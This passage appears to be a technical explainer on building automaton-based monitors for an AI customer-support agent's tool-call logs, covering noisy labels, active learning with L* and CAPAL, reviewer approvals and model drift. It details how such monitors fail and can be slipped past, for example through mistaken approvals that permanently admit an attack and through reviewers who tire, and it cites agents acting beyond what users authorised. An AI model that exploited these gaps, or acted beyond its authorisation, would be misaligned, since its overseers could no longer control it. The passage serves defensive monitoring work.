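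Logs can also contain entries unrelated to the agent's work, such as a regular "heartbeat" message about free memory. Suppose a heartbeat falls between read and summary in one run and between summary and send in another. The last-event automaton learns that a heartbeat can follow read and that send can follow a heartbeat. It therefore accepts the run read, heartbeat, send, in which the agent skipped the summary. The state after a heartbeat holds no information about earlier events, so one irrelevant event can remove a constraint that the monitor relied on.

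*Cleaning Logs for Downstream Tasks (Registered Report)* (Yazdi, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes LogPurifier, a program that looks for such messages by measuring how closely each type of event is tied to the others.

1. For each occurrence of event x, find the first y that follows it before the next x. The score is 1 divided by the distance between them, or 0 if there is no such y.
2. Average these scores over all occurrences of x. Do the same backwards, for events that come before x.
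3. Give x the highest average it reaches with any other event in either direction.
4. Group the events by their scores and remove the group with the lowest ones.

In the report's example, a system sends and checks messages, while a memory message appears at random. Sending and checking each score 0.875 and the memory message scores 0.75, so the program removes the memory message.

However, the program as described removes the lowest-scoring group even if every event is relevant. In the support agent's ten runs, summary and send always occur together and each score 1. Search scores 0.80 and read scores 0.78. If the program puts search and read in one group, it will delete both from the log, and the monitor will no longer detect an agent that replies without reading the ticket.

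The registered report by Yazdi and colleagues has no results yet, because it sets out experiments that the team has not yet run. They plan to generate at least 1,000 traces from each of 11 or more known automata and add irrelevant messages until these make up 10 to 90 per cent of all entries. They will then compare the automata learned from the original and cleaned logs with the true ones, and repeat this 30 times for each system. A second experiment will test anomaly detection on the logs of large computer systems. The team will also measure how often the program removes relevant messages.

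These experiments will cover only irrelevant messages. LogPurifier looks for message types that occur at random, and it cannot find a harmful step between two ordinary events. Yazdi and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2017 method by Conforti, La Rosa and ter Hofstede, which removes infrequent transitions and so is subject to the dilemma described above.

### Wrong outcome labels

Learners such as RPNI, and classifiers that predict failure, need labels showing which runs were acceptable. If the engineer uses the labels only to select training runs, a bad run labelled as good adds bad behaviour to the training log, and a good run labelled as bad leaves a gap in it. If the learner uses the labels directly, the effect of a wrong label depends on whether the learner has to fit all of them.

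Suppose a reviewer mistakenly marks one of the six runs with the sequence read, summary, send as unacceptable. No automaton can both accept and reject the same sequence, so RPNI cannot find one that fits all the labels. If the mislabelled sequence occurs only once, such an automaton exists, but RPNI has to build in an exception for that sequence.

Dana Angluin and Philip Laird showed in *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988) that a learner can cope with random errors by choosing the model that disagrees with the fewest labels. Let η be the probability that a label is wrong. The true model disagrees with a share η of the labels. A model that misclassifies a share ε of runs disagrees with a larger share, because on those runs it disagrees whenever the label is right:

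(1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = η + ε(1 − 2η).

The difference between the two models is ε(1 − 2η). The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse of its square, which gives the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². For a finite number *M* of candidate models, Angluin and Laird proved that

n ≥ 2 ln(2M/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

labelled examples are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model then misclassifies less than a share ε of runs. The support agent has about a million candidate automata with one state per tool. The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

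| Error rate η | Labels the true model disagrees with | Labels a model wrong on 10% of runs disagrees with | Factor | Labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 1 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10.8% | 1.04 | 3,700 |
| 0.15 | 15% | 22% | 2.04 | 7,200 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 26% | 2.78 | 9,800 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 42% | 25 | 87,800 |

If the engineer knows that every label is right, one run that contradicts a model rules it out, so a simpler argument gives a figure of about 170 runs.

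The theorem requires that the examples are independent and that every run's label has the same probability of being wrong. This probability must be below one half, and the learner must know an upper limit on it. The true model must be among the candidates, and someone must be able to find the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels. A computer can search a million automata for it, but with 24 events there would be 2⁶⁰⁰.

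*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) shows that a learner that has to fit every example can fail when only 1 per cent of the training labels are wrong. The experiments used the Tomita languages, seven standard test problems with two symbols and automata of two to five states. The exact learner, DFA-inductor, searches for the smallest automaton that agrees with all the labels. With correct labels, it solved all seven problems. With 1 per cent of the training labels flipped, it ran out of memory on five of them. On the other two, its accuracy was 95 and 94 per cent, and it produced automata with 12 and 10 states instead of the correct 2 and 3. The extra states were presumably exceptions for the wrong labels.

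Their own learner, DeepDFA, is a small neural network that starts with a probability for every possible transition. It adjusts these probabilities to predict the labels, while a setting called the temperature gradually pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, until the network works like an ordinary automaton. It doesn't have to fit every label, and with 1 per cent of labels wrong, it still found an automaton of the right size with perfect accuracy on all seven problems. On one four-state problem, the researchers tested error rates up to 50 per cent, and accuracy on new sequences stayed at 100 per cent for rates up to 15 per cent. This result is plausible because, by Angluin and Laird's formula, 15 per cent of random errors only doubles the number of examples needed.

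Another test used random automata with 10 to 30 states. With 1 per cent of labels wrong, DFA-inductor solved none of these problems. DeepDFA's average accuracy was between 93.6 and 99.6 per cent, but some of its automata were much too large, averaging 55 states on one set of problems where the true automata had at most 30. With correct labels, its accuracy was at least 99.9 per cent. This comparison overstates the effect of the errors, because the figures for correct labels average the best five of ten attempts, while those for wrong labels include all ten.

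In another test, Umili and Capobianco added noise to the symbols themselves. An extended version of DeepDFA accepts a probability for each possible symbol, but DFA-inductor needs a single symbol, so they gave it the most likely one. As the noise increased, DeepDFA's accuracy fell more slowly than DFA-inductor's. The same approach could help when a language model assigns events to categories, since it could output a probability for each category instead of a single label.

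Agent logs are harder to learn from than these test problems, whose training sets contained about equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sequences, with wrong labels spread at random. Real labelling errors often have a common cause. For example, an automatic check that counts a run as successful whenever the customer receives an email will approve every run in which the agent sent the email but skipped the summary. If 5 per cent of runs are of this kind, the overall error rate is only 5 per cent, but all of these runs are mislabelled.

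More data does not correct a systematic labelling error. In 1,000 runs, all 50 that skipped the summary are labelled "acceptable", and in 10,000 runs, all 500 are. In both cases, the model that disagrees with the fewest labels allows the step from read to send. If the errors were random, at a rate of 20 per cent, about 40 of the 50 runs would be labelled correctly, and the learner would forbid the step. A reviewer who always gives the same wrong answer causes the same problem as a systematic labelling error.

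Checking the runs by a different method can expose labelling errors. Huang and colleagues, for example, used hand-written rules to find violations in retail runs that the benchmark had counted as successful. A team can do this on a small scale by reading a random sample of runs and comparing its own verdicts with the labels. If 5 per cent of runs share an error, a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one of them.

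## Errors in the feedback used to correct the model

The team can't tell from a log whether a run missing from it is acceptable. If the support agent searches three times, or sends an email straight after reading a ticket, the team has to ask a reviewer, run a test or have a language model judge the run. The answer then changes the reference model, even if the answer is wrong.

### Learning by asking questions

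In 1987, Dana Angluin published L∗, an algorithm that learns a DFA through two kinds of query to a "teacher". A membership query checks whether a given sequence is acceptable. An equivalence query checks whether a given automaton is right, and if it isn't, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly. According to lecture notes from the University of Warsaw, membership queries alone are never enough, because infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite set of answers. Equivalence queries alone would be enough in theory, since the learner could try every automaton in turn, but this would take far too long.

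Suppose an agent has two tools: `toggle`, which locks a customer's account if it is open and opens it if locked, and `note`, which writes a comment. A complete run is acceptable if it leaves the account as it was, so the number of toggles must be even. L∗ keeps a table with a row for each prefix (a beginning of a run) and a column for each suffix (a possible continuation). Each cell records whether the prefix followed by the suffix is acceptable. At first the only suffix is the empty one.

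| Prefix | Followed by nothing |
|---|---|
| (empty) | yes |
| toggle | no |
| note | yes |
| toggle, toggle | yes |
| toggle, note | no |

L∗ starts with membership queries for the empty prefix and its two one-event extensions, toggle and note. The row for toggle differs from the row for the empty prefix, so it represents a second state, and L∗ also queries the extensions of toggle. Both match an existing row, so the table is closed and L∗ can build an automaton. The automaton has two states, toggle switches between them, and note leaves the state unchanged. The equivalence query confirms the automaton after five membership queries.

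Other rules need more columns. In *A research agenda for active automata learning*, Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues (2026) use the example of a protocol that allows one start message followed by any number of data messages. With only the empty suffix, a run that has not begun looks the same as one that wrongly began with data, because neither is acceptable. The first automaton therefore accepts data followed by start, and the teacher returns that sequence as a counterexample. L∗ then adds start as a second suffix. Appending start makes the empty run acceptable but not the run that began with data, so L∗ puts the two prefixes in separate states.

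When engineers use L∗ on ordinary software, the teacher can answer a membership query by running the program. For a monitor, however, the question is whether the agent should behave in a certain way, which running the agent can't answer. Asking people is slow. For an automaton with 25 states and 24 events, the first column alone has 601 rows, which would take a reviewer 50 hours at five minutes each. The reviewer would also have to judge many sequences that no agent would ever produce.

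### Random tests in place of the equivalence query

Nobody can normally confirm that a model of a deployed system is completely right. In practice, the learner tests the automaton on random sequences and accepts it if no test exposes an error. If the automaton is wrong on at least a share ε of sequences, the chance that *q* independent tests all miss this is at most e^(−ε*q*). In round *r*, counting from zero, the learner therefore runs

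q = (ln(1/δ) + (r + 1) ln 2) / ε

tests, rounded up. The chance of accepting such an automaton is then at most δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, which adds up to no more than δ. With ε and δ both at 0.005, the first round needs 1,199 tests and the 250th about 35,700.

The guarantee applies only to sequences drawn the same way as the tests. If we pick each event in a sequence from the support agent's four with equal probability, and sequences average 99 events, only about one in 5,000 is a normal complete run. An automaton that rejects everything would then have a 79 per cent chance of passing all 1,199 tests. Drawing the tests from the agent's own runs would solve this, but ordinary use contains few attacks, so the tests would seldom check whether the automaton wrongly accepts an attack.

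More systematic tests can also miss errors. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) reports that a randomised version of the W-method, a standard way to generate tests from an automaton, sometimes missed a counterexample, so the learner accepted an automaton that was too small. *CEDAR* (2026), which learns automata for agents that act in a simulated or physical environment, tests each automaton by following a shortest path to an accepting state. It stops when a run succeeds and no counterexample has appeared within its budget. This is good evidence that the chosen path works, but not that the automaton rejects bad paths, which a monitor also has to do.

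### What wrong answers do to L∗

L∗ in its original form assumes that every answer is right. To see what happens otherwise, Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, generated random automata with 3 to 20 or so events and up to about 50 states. They corrupted the teacher's answers in three ways:

- They flipped each answer with a small probability.
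- They randomly changed events in the sequence before the teacher judged it.
- They added a counter that went up or down with each event, and the teacher accepted every sequence that ended with the counter at zero or below, as well as the correct ones.

The learner was an optimised version of L∗ that used random tests instead of equivalence queries and stopped after at most 250 rounds. The teacher always repeated its first answer to a question, so asking again could not correct an error.

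The distance between two languages is the probability that a random sequence belongs to one but not the other. The information gain is the distance from the true language to the noisy teacher, divided by the distance from the true language to the learned automaton. A gain above 1 means the automaton is closer to the true language than the answers it was learned from.

| Kind of error | Teacher wrong on | Learned automaton wrong on | Average gain |
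|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | 1% | 12.6% | 0.07 |
| Flipped answers | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.75 |
| Flipped answers | 0.1% | 0.006% | 15.8 |
| Changed events | 0.92% | 5.4% | 0.17 |
| Changed events | 0.12% | 0.03% | 4.1 |
| Counter | 1.2% | 2.6% | 0.48 |
| Counter | 0.025% | 0.035% | 0.71 |

When random errors were very rare, L∗ removed nearly all of them, but with 1 per cent of answers flipped, its result was more than twelve times worse than the teacher. As noted earlier, a learner can tolerate 15 per cent of random label errors if it chooses the model that disagrees with the fewest labels. L∗ instead adds states to fit every answer. In an extended study with the same title by Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024), the true automata had at most 60 states, but the learned ones averaged 67 with 0.1 per cent of answers flipped and 183 with 1 per cent flipped.

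The break-even point for flipped answers was near 0.25 per cent, although another set of 60 automata in the extended study had a gain of 2.6 at that rate. The break-even point also depends on sequence length. With 0.1 per cent of answers flipped, the gain was 8.9 for sequences averaging 99 events but only 2.3 for those averaging nine events, a length closer to that of many agent runs.

With the counter, the gain stayed below 1 at every error level, and the learned automaton was usually closer to the noisy teacher than to the truth. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the errors. They prove that randomly flipped answers almost surely produce a language that no computer program could list, so there is no rule behind the errors for L∗ to find. The counter's errors do follow a rule, and L∗ starts to learn it. They conclude that L∗ works better the less structure the errors have,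 but the table supports this only when errors are rare. At an error level of about 1 per cent, random errors did more damage than the counter.

The extended study also tested a teacher that accepted each faulty run with probability one half, where the faulty runs were all those that began with a certain sequence. The learned automaton was somewhat closer to the correct language than to one that includes all the faulty runs, with distance ratios of 1.2 to 1.3. This result deserves little weight, because the published average distances violate the triangle inequality. In the first group, the automaton's distances to the two languages add up to 0.0067, but the languages are 0.0080 apart.

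### Why asking a language model again may not help

A language model can answer thousands of membership queries quickly, so each can be asked several times, but taking the majority answer does not always reduce its errors. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) show why in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*. They call an error persistent if the model gives the wrong answer to a question more than half the time. Repeating such a question makes the majority answer more consistent but also more likely to be wrong. If the model is right about a particular run 40 per cent of the time, a single answer is wrong with probability 60 per cent, the majority of 11 answers with probability 75 per cent, and the majority of 101 with probability 98 per cent.

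They put questions about divisibility by three to GPT-4o-mini, asking each one 30 times. For several numbers, it was wrong more often than right.

### How CAPAL compares prefixes

Their algorithm, CAPAL, keeps L∗'s two kinds of query. To decide whether two prefixes lead to the same state, it compares the membership answers for both prefixes over many suffixes, so it doesn't rely on any single answer.

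Let η be the probability that an answer is wrong, and suppose that errors are independent. If two prefixes lead to the same state, their true answers agree for every suffix. The recorded answers disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

p₀ = η(1 − η) + (1 − η)η = 2η(1 − η).

Chen and colleagues call this the noise floor. For η = 0.1 it is 0.18, so even two equivalent prefixes will disagree on about 18 per cent of suffixes. CAPAL treats them as equivalent if they disagree on a share of at most p₀ + τ, where

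τ = min(τ_max, √(ln(2/α) / (2m))).

Here *m* is the number of suffixes, α is the accepted chance of wrongly separating equivalent prefixes, and τ_max is the maximum tolerance. The algorithm then works in a loop.

1. Ask a few dozen membership queries to estimate η, and set the noise floor with a cautious upper estimate.
2. Group the prefixes into states with the comparison test.
3. Extend each prefix by every event. If an extension matches no known state, add it as a new prefix.
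4. Check that the same event always leads from one state to one state. If it doesn't, add a suffix that separates the prefixes. CAPAL finds this suffix with a discrimination tree, which stores the suffixes that distinguish known states.
5. Build the automaton. Mark each state as accepting or rejecting by the majority of the answers for its prefixes, unless a counterexample has already settled it.
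6. Ask an equivalence query. If there is a counterexample, replace the stored answer with the correct one. If the counterexample reveals a wrong transition, add a suffix that exposes it, and repeat from step 2.

One of the paper's examples has the same structure as the toggle agent, with an error rate of 10 per cent. The teacher persistently misclassifies a single toggle as acceptable. CAPAL still finds two states, because the answers for the empty prefix and for toggle disagree on 37.5 per cent of suffixes, above the 30 per cent threshold. Its first automaton has the right transitions but marks both states as accepting. The equivalence query returns toggle as a counterexample, CAPAL corrects the second state, and the next automaton is right.

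The percentages suggest that this comparison used eight suffixes. With so few, the cap on τ matters because two equivalent prefixes have about a 16 per cent chance of disagreeing on three or more suffixes, which would make the test wrongly separate them. Without the cap, the formula would require 128 suffixes to give a tolerance of 0.12 at α = 0.05.

The toggle agent is also an easy case because its two states give opposite answers for every suffix. If two states differ on only a share *d* of suffixes, the expected disagreement at η = 0.1 is 0.18 + 0.64*d*, which exceeds 0.3 only if *d* is more than about 19 per cent. For example, if an agent must obtain approval before a payment, the states with and without approval differ only on suffixes that contain a payment. If such suffixes are rare, the test will usually join the two states, and CAPAL then needs a counterexample to separate them.

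### How well CAPAL worked

Chen and colleagues used automata with 2 to 50 states. Each automaton had a short description in ordinary language. In four versions of the experiment, GPT-4o answered the membership queries itself. It either answered directly, reasoned first, had a second pass check the reasoning, or reasoned with the help of similar examples whose answers were known. In a fifth version, it wrote a program from the description, and the program answered every membership query. The equivalence queries were always answered correctly.

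The table gives the share of automata that each algorithm learned exactly. LearnAnyway, published by Angluin and others in 1997, uses counterexamples to replace suspected wrong answers.

| Source of membership answers | Wrong answers | L∗ | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15.6% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% |
| Reasoning first | 6.8% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning and verification | 4.4% | 42.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
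| Reasoning with examples | 4.7% | 53.6% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| Program written by the model | 1.3% | 67.8% | 78.6% | 92.8% |

CAPAL beat L∗ in every row of the table, but better answers helped more than a better algorithm. With L∗, replacing direct answers with a program raised the result from 7.1 to 67.8 per cent. With direct answers, replacing L∗ with CAPAL raised it only to 25 per cent. The paper describes a set of 200 automata, but every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/28, so these results probably come from 28 automata. The gap between 82.1 and 71.4 per cent would then be three automata.

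CAPAL also needed fewer calls to the language model than LearnAnyway, for example 29 instead of 52 per automaton when the model reasoned with examples. In a separate test with artificial errors, EDSM, a state-merging method that needs no membership queries, could be more efficient once the error rate passed about 18 per cent.

### The equivalence query in a deployed system

CAPAL's proof of correctness assumes that equivalence queries are always answered correctly. Correct answers would eventually expose even structured errors in the membership answers, which the comparison test may miss. For example, if a language model approves every run that ends in an email, two different states can get identical answers for every suffix ending in an email and look equivalent.

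A support team has three imperfect substitutes.

| Substitute | What it can find | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer examines alarms | acceptable runs that the model rejects | the reviewer may be wrong |
| An incident or complaint | harmful runs that the model accepted | it comes after the harm, if at all |
| Simulated attacks | harmful runs that the model accepts | it finds only attacks that someone thought to simulate |

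None of the three can establish that no counterexample is left.

Chen and colleagues made the equivalence query miss an existing counterexample with a probability of up to 10 per cent, and CAPAL typically still learned 80 to 95 per cent of the automata. When it repeated each query up to four times and stopped only if all four found no counterexample, accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent. Four independent misses at 10 per cent have a probability of 1 in 10,000. But errors in equivalence queries can also be persistent. A set of simulated attacks that never changes an email's recipient will miss that attack on every repetition.

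The tests of CAPAL did not include false counterexamples, which a reviewer examining alarms can easily produce. CAPAL treats the label of a counterexample as certain and lets it override the other answers. If two counterexamples with opposite labels lead to the same state, CAPAL treats the state as too broad and tries to split it. One wrong verdict from a reviewer could therefore make it add states that correspond to nothing in the agent's behaviour.

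### Mistaken approvals

Suppose the support agent goes from read to send, and the monitor pauses the run. The reviewer thinks the email is a receipt and approves it, and the team adds the transition to the model. If the email was part of an attack, the approval has the same effect as a contaminated log. The monitor accepts the attack from then on, so reviewers don't get another chance to notice the mistake.

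An attacker who keeps trying is therefore more likely to succeed. The table gives the chance that a reviewer has approved at least one attack, assuming that reviews are independent and that one approval is enough to change the model.

| Bad runs the reviewer misses | After 1 alarm | After 5 alarms | After 10 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 11% | 11% | 44% | 69% |
| 17% | 17% | 61% | 84% |

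Recent evidence suggests that people who approve an agent's actions one at a time may miss most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A language-model classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

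Anthropic sells the classifier as part of its product. The testers might have taken more care on their own projects, and the experiment concerned routine permission requests, not alarms from a monitor. But the fall during a session suggests that a similar fall could occur when a reviewer works through a long queue of mostly false alarms.

The classifier makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 8 to 30 per cent. The classifier also missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that found a miss rate of 81 per cent in 128 ambiguous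 scenarios. Ambiguous cases are harder than typical ones, so this figure does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, but a monitor's alarms may well include many such cases.

A low overall error rate can hide these misses. In the earlier example, where 4.5 per cent of alarms are real, a grader that approves 17 per cent of the bad runs and rejects 0.4 per cent of the good ones would give wrong answers only about 1.2 per cent of the time. Most of its errors would be approvals of bad runs, whereas CAPAL's noise floor assumes that errors fall independently on all questions.

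In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted an earlier request or approval too broadly. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the change's history. Running the classifier again would probably produce the same error.

### Independent reviewers

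Reviewers tend to find the same cases hard, so requiring two of them to approve a run before the model changes prevents fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent. If two reviewers each independently missed 17 per cent of bad runs, both would wrongly approve about 3 per cent. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers caught only 6 (5 per cent) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but 15 per cent of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have lowered the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent.

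A second reviewer is more useful when given different information from the first. One might read the customer's request while the other compares the recipient with the address on the ticket. But extra information can also make a reviewer worse. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations and the tools' results from its classifier, so that neither a persuasive agent nor text planted by an attacker can affect its decisions. Including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching unauthorised actions.

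The form of the question may also affect how carefully people review. Users of Claude Code reject 3 per cent of permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. They may dislike more of the plans, but they evidently read them. A team could approve individual runs quickly but treat any change to the model as a separate decision, showing the reviewer the proposed transition and several runs that contain it.

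The team can plant known bad runs among the alarms, as Anthropic did, to check how reliable its reviewers are. If a reviewer catches all of 60 planted runs, the reviewer's miss rate for runs of that kind is probably below 5 per cent.

### Executable checks

If a rule can be stated exactly, checking it with a program works better than repeatedly asking a language model. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, programs written by the language model had the lowest error rate, 1.3 per cent, and required one call to the model per automaton. For the support agent, such a program could check that every email comes after a summary and goes to the address on the ticket.

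A mistake in the program is as persistent as one in a language model's judgement, but an engineer can read the code, test it on known runs and correct it once for all future answers. The experiment used precise descriptions, such as "an even number of a's", whereas a language model that has to turn "reply only when appropriate" into code must first decide what that means, and may decide wrongly. If the program is right and has the data it needs, the monitor can run it directly instead of using it to train an automaton.

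### Reversible approvals

Some wrong approvals will get through whatever the team does, so the team should be able to withdraw them. This requires a record of each approval, with the run, the reviewer, the reason and the transition it added. With last-event merging, the engineer simply deletes the transition unless other approved runs contain it. With L∗, CAPAL or RPNI, one answer can affect many states, so the engineer has to remove the answer and learn the automaton again from the rest.

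An approval should cover no more than what the reviewer examined. If the reviewer approves one receipt sent without a summary, adding the transition from read to send to the model permits every other email without a summary. An automaton that records only tool names can't distinguish receipts from other emails. The engineer can allow that one run without changing the model or, if a reliable check can identify receipts, introduce a separate event for them.

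Broad approvals accumulate easily in Claude Code's permission settings. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands. Nearly all of these users had a rule that allowed any command, or one that allowed programs such as Python to run, which has much the same effect. Claude Code's new mode ignores these broad rules but leaves them in the settings, so they take effect again when the user switches to another mode. If a monitor overrides a mistaken approval without deleting it, the forbidden transition can likewise return the next time someone rebuilds the model from the stored approvals.

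## Updating the model when the system changes

A reference model describes how the agent behaved while it produced the training logs. Drift, a change in the agent's normal behaviour, makes the model out of date even if the logs were clean and every reviewer judged correctly.

### How different changes show in the alarms

| Change | Example for the support agent | Typical alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | it searches more often | known steps in unusual proportions, so mainly high surprise |
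| Revised prompt | it now sends the email before writing the summary | many alarms at the same few transitions, starting on one day |
| New tool | it can translate | events outside the alphabet |
| New users or tasks | business customers bring long disputes | alarms on the new requests only |
| Changed memory | it has stored a note about how to treat one customer | alarms that build up slowly and differ between customers |

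Suppose a new language model makes the agent search after reading in 90 per cent of runs, up from 40 per cent, and search again after 50 per cent of searches, up from 20 per cent. The automaton can still follow every run, but the 7-bit limit from the earlier example, which flags runs with four or more searches, now flags 11 per cent of runs instead of 0.3 per cent.

Some changes cause no alarms. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting drift in an agent's memory, distinguishes changes in the choice of tool, the arguments and the order of calls. A model whose alphabet contains only tool names misses changes in the arguments, such as a stranger being copied into every email.

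A stale model can also be too lenient. Suppose the company revises the prompt so that the agent must search before every reply. The new runs all follow existing transitions, so nobody has a reason to update the model. But the old model still assigns a probability of 0.6 to the step from read to summary, so the monitor won't flag an agent that ignores the new instruction. To catch this, the team has to track how often the agent takes each transition as well as the number of alarms.

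The team may not know that the system has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update a language model's weights and safety policies without changing its address. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

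### Telling drift from a fault

Either a broken knowledge base or a new language model can make the agent search repeatedly. The team can start by checking whether the unusual alarms began soon after a recorded change. If they did, the change probably caused them, but the new behaviour may still be harmful.

A more direct test is to give the agent a fixed set of old requests, with simulated tools that return the recorded results. If the unusual steps appear here too, the agent itself has changed. If they don't, the cause is more likely to be the live tools or the new requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for such comparisons, the share of requests for which two versions of a system choose different outcomes, such as answering or escalating:

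D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)].

Here g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions select for request x. If the value is above zero, there are requests to inspect, but the new outcomes may be better than the old ones.

The team also needs to know how often two runs of the same version differ on the same input. In tests cited by *A Calibrated Instrument*, this happened 2.8 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0 per cent for GPT-4. Whole tool sequences can vary far more. If the support agent picked one of its three logged sequences at random for every ticket, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two runs of the same version would differ 54 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²), so a D of 0.54 would not be evidence of drift.

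The threshold for detecting a change must also account for sample sizes. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, simulated a monitor that turns an agent's written reasoning into lists of numbers and compares the average of 100 recent runs with that of 500 approved ones. When the threshold was set by splitting the 500 approved runs into halves and measuring how far apart their averages were, the monitor flagged unchanged agents about 90 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5. The threshold was too low because the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the halves, but to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the comparison the monitor makes.

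Drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the approved runs corrected the error. The monitor then flagged all seven agents that had changed and none of the ten that hadn't. The test was easy because the data were artificial and the simulated change was large.

Alarm counts need similar care. If a team expects a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and that rate is correct, the probability of nine or more alarms in 300 runs is about 0.4 per cent. But if the team set the limit using 99 held-out runs, the true rate could easily be 2 per cent, and the probability of nine or more alarms would then be about 15 per cent.

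Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore use two thresholds. When the difference exceeds the first, a person reviews a sample of runs while the agent keeps working. The agent goes offline if the difference exceeds 1.5 times that threshold or if the first warning lasts too long. For an agent that can send emails or payments, it seems sensible to treat an unexplained change as a fault until someone has read some of the runs.

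### What carries over to another language model

Cho and colleagues used customer-service traces from four 2025 language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The automaton that fully replayed all of the traces was built from all four sets. The table shows, for each agent, the results of building the automaton, or training the failure classifier, on one model's traces and testing it on another's.

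| Agent | Replay fitness on another model | Failure AUROC, same model | Failure AUROC, another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.962 | 0.926 | 0.773 |
| Retail | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Telecom | 0.990 | 0.956 | 0.905 |
| Mean | 0.975 | 0.877 | 0.786 |

It is hard to predict how much worse the classifier will perform after the language model changes. On the airline agent, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.92 depending on the pair of models. A team that changes the language model should therefore retest its failure predictor before relying on it.

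The fitness of 0.962 also looks better than it is. Airline runs average about 25 events, so roughly one event per run had no transition. A missing-step alarm would flag as few as 4 per cent of runs if these events were concentrated in a few runs, but nearly all runs if they were spread evenly.

Cho and colleagues conclude that all four models follow the same sequences of tool calls and differ only in how often they take each step. The figures below 1.000 contradict this, because some models took steps that never occurred in another model's training traces. The combined automaton's perfect score is weak evidence for their claim, because the automaton had been given traces from every model it was tested on.

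Full replay would be weak evidence even without this overlap, because it ignores frequencies and anything the alphabet leaves out. When Cho and colleagues reduced the coding agent SWE-agent to two symbols, one for each role in the conversation, fitness was still 1.000. With that alphabet, an agent could replace every tool it uses and its logs would still replay perfectly. Using tool names as symbols doesn't solve the problem. Successful and failed customer-service runs gave the same automaton, so a change of language model could turn many successes into failures without lowering fitness.

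Low fitness on replay can show that a system has changed completely, but high fitness doesn't show that it has stayed the same. When Cho and colleagues replayed runs from one dataset through the automaton learned from another, fitness was between 0.00 and 0.51.

### Praetor's update procedure

Dang's gateway Praetor adds new behaviour to its model only after a person has approved it.

1. The gateway blocks a call that the model doesn't allow and records it.
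2. A reviewer decides whether the call was legitimate.
3. If so, the call joins a queue of approved additions.
4. At a scheduled time, for example every night, a program adds the queued sequences to the model. It rebuilds only the states and transitions that these sequences reach and leaves the rest alone.

The gateway keeps running during the rebuild. When the program that compares texts changes, the team has to process the whole log again instead of doing a partial rebuild, because the change invalidates all the stored limits on text arguments.

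To test the procedure, Dang replaced a randomly chosen 20 per cent of the agent's tools.

| Model | Benign tasks that failed |
|---|---|
| Before the change | 2.0% |
| Old model after the change | 24.0% |
| After one update with 350 approved sequences | 3.8% |

One update therefore removed about nine tenths of the additional failures. Dang estimates that it would take 8.75 hours of an analyst's time, at 90 seconds per sequence. At the five minutes per run assumed earlier, it would take 29 hours. The update needed nearly as many sequences as the 400 runs used to train the original model. The experiment covered only benign tasks, so it doesn't show whether the updated model stopped attacks as well as the old one.

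In practice, the procedure may take more than one nightly update. Because Praetor deletes rarely used states, a new sequence that a reviewer has approved once might disappear in the rebuild unless the program exempts it. Blocking also prevents the team from seeing the later steps of a new workflow. If the agent gives up at the first of three unknown calls, the team may need three rounds of approval to allow the whole workflow. Recording complete runs in a test environment before the change goes live would avoid this.

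### How automatic updates absorb a deterioration

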